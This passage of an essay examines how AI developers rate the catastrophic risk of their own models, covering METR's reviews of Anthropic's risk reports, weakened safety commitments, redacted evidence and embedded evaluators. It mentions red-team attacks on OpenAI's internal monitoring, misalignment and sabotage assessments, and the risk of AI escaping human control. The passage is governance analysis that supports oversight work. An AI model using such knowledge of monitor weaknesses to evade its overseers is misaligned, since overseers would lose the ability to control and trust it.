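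An honest person could rate the risk "low" in a report and still think a disaster is quite likely eventually. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 this year and grows by half every year as models improve. The total risk over ten years is then about 11%, compared with 1% if the yearly risk stayed the same. So someone who accepts both the rating and an estimate like Hubinger's must expect either that future reports will show higher risk or that the catastrophe will come from another developer. A reader who sees "low" in every report for the next five years, while the staff remain as worried as ever, should ask whether it is the ratings or the staff's worries that no longer reflect the evidence.

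### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly reported on one model at a time. Each publishes a new model's test results and compares them with the levels of dangerous ability defined in its safety framework. OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, has two such levels, "high" and "critical". Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger, such as help with cyberattacks.

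This approach tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic's report assesses how likely a catastrophe is overall. Outsiders can check a threshold more easily because they can repeat the test. But a model may be below every threshold and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested, and several developers' models may together pose a large risk that no single document covers. Anthropic's broader assessment is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends much more on judgement.

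Outsiders have examined the companies in different ways. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 onwards. For OpenAI, it lists a pre-release evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR had run the same kind of test at Anthropic in March 2026, also with some success. Google took part in METR's joint study with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, and according to backlist the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

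### Commitments that changed

NASA loosened its rules while the shuttle was flying, and AI developers have also revised theirs. The third version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized this change in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

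Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the company had made mistakes on other matters, but thought its record of costly decisions outweighed them. His examples included aggressive filtering of biological information and the delayed release of its Mythos model. These decisions cost Anthropic money and are good evidence that it will sometimes accept a loss for safety. They are weaker evidence about the dropped commitment, because it would have mattered most when keeping it meant a much larger loss.

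In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly. The reasoning, similar to Anthropic's, is that a company that holds back alone may give up its lead without making anyone safer. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can free all the others to relax their requirements.

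A developer can revise its policy in good faith. Companies wrote the early policies for models they had not yet built, and some of the tests they relied on have stopped working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that models were scoring so well on the company's best tests of research ability that the results no longer distinguished one level of danger from another. NASA's changes were suspicious because NASA relaxed a rule when keeping it would have hindered flying. A reader can look for the same pattern by comparing the date of a revision with the date of the result it affects.

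### Six questions for a reader

These cases suggest some questions to ask about any developer's assessment of its own work:

- Who wrote it?
- What result would have stopped the release?
- Did the company fix the threshold before it saw the results?
- What did outsiders see?
- Do the staff disagree with it?
- Which way would an error pay?

Anthropic wrote its own report, which includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is one of the models assessed, so its review may catch errors but cannot count as independent. The 2025 pilot is more reassuring because it lists four authors and two internal reviewers, one of whom was Hubinger. He thinks AI may well kill everyone, so he has little wish to play down the danger, and he is much closer to the evidence than NASA's managers were.

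The August report could have done little to stop the models' release, because it appeared a month after the date it covers and the models were already in use, at least inside Anthropic. The company reviews new models before using them internally, and a bad result would have to make a difference at that stage. Because Anthropic has dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, outsiders can't point to a result that would oblige it to stop.

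Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between the February and August reports, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold for automated research turned out to matter. In the published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the increase at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

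The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When a company reports that it is just below a threshold, readers need to know the margin of error.

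METR has seen quite different material in its reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In a later review of a report on the model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the withheld passages and judged whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding them. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used further non-public material and found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

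| Review | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Unredacted drafts, an internal review and interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and extra non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
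| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The criticism in May had an effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published an updated review as well as the original.

**Staff disagreement.** Hubinger and Coxon were both talking about the next several years, so neither contradicted a "low" rating for the models of July 2026. The employees who spoke to Axios in November came closer, because they doubted that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Those models were probably newer than the ones in the report, so the employees' doubts don't show that the rating was wrong, but they suggest it may have gone out of date in about four months.

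Underestimating the risk would have helped Anthropic in the short run, because it was about to sell shares and a high rating might have forced it to delay products. That is a reason to discount the "low" rating somewhat, but not the change from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic made against its own interest even though it thought it could have defended the old rating.

Together, the answers support the view that the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Most of that confidence should come from the models' limited abilities, and very little of it applies to their successors.

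### Evaluators inside the company

Several of these questions are hard to answer from outside. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and he wants every frontier developer to do the same. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the arrangement began in October. Six people from METR received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, although it could have vetoed publication of the misalignment review.

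A developer can withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of AI research at the company. METR had studied internal data and interviewed researchers from August to October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

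That judgement was uncertain. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) left out this uncertainty and said the company was developing AI "twice as quickly as last year". Because the evidence was redacted, readers had only METR's stated uncertainty to tell them how firm the number was.

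Outside scrutiny has nevertheless already uncovered a break-in that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic had looked for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three. It found the fourth, from January, only because it was gathering transcripts to show METR and noticed a set that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic looked harder once it had to show its records to someone else, and this did not require METR to be especially clever or independent.

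*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is the strongest attack on the arrangement, and answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people, and no power that Anthropic could not take away. A bank cannot remove the supervisors whom a government places inside it, which weakens Amodei's earlier comparison of the evaluators to those supervisors.

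Money may help with the staffing problem, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The social ties are harder to remove because the people who understand these systems best have often worked for the companies. Joe Benton, for example, joined METR from Anthropic's safety team, so he knows where to look for problems but will be assessing the work of former colleagues.

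The more serious difficulty is that evaluators depend on the company for access. An evaluator that a company can exclude has a reason to keep its criticism tolerable, even if nobody makes a threat. METR's record here is fairly good. It rejected the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's conclusions in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it more access that autumn. But none of the reviews in the table concluded that the risk was high, so nobody yet knows what would happen if METR said that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use. A law that guaranteed access, or an independent body that chose the evaluators, would remove much of the pressure.

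Even a fully independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Cotra was writing for herself, but she works at METR, so she was arguing that her own employer's task is not yet well defined. NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was badly wrong, but it was specific enough for the loss of two shuttles to refute it. AI companies could make similarly specific claims about smaller matters, such as the share of planted attacks that a monitoring system will miss, and put them in writing before evaluators run the test.
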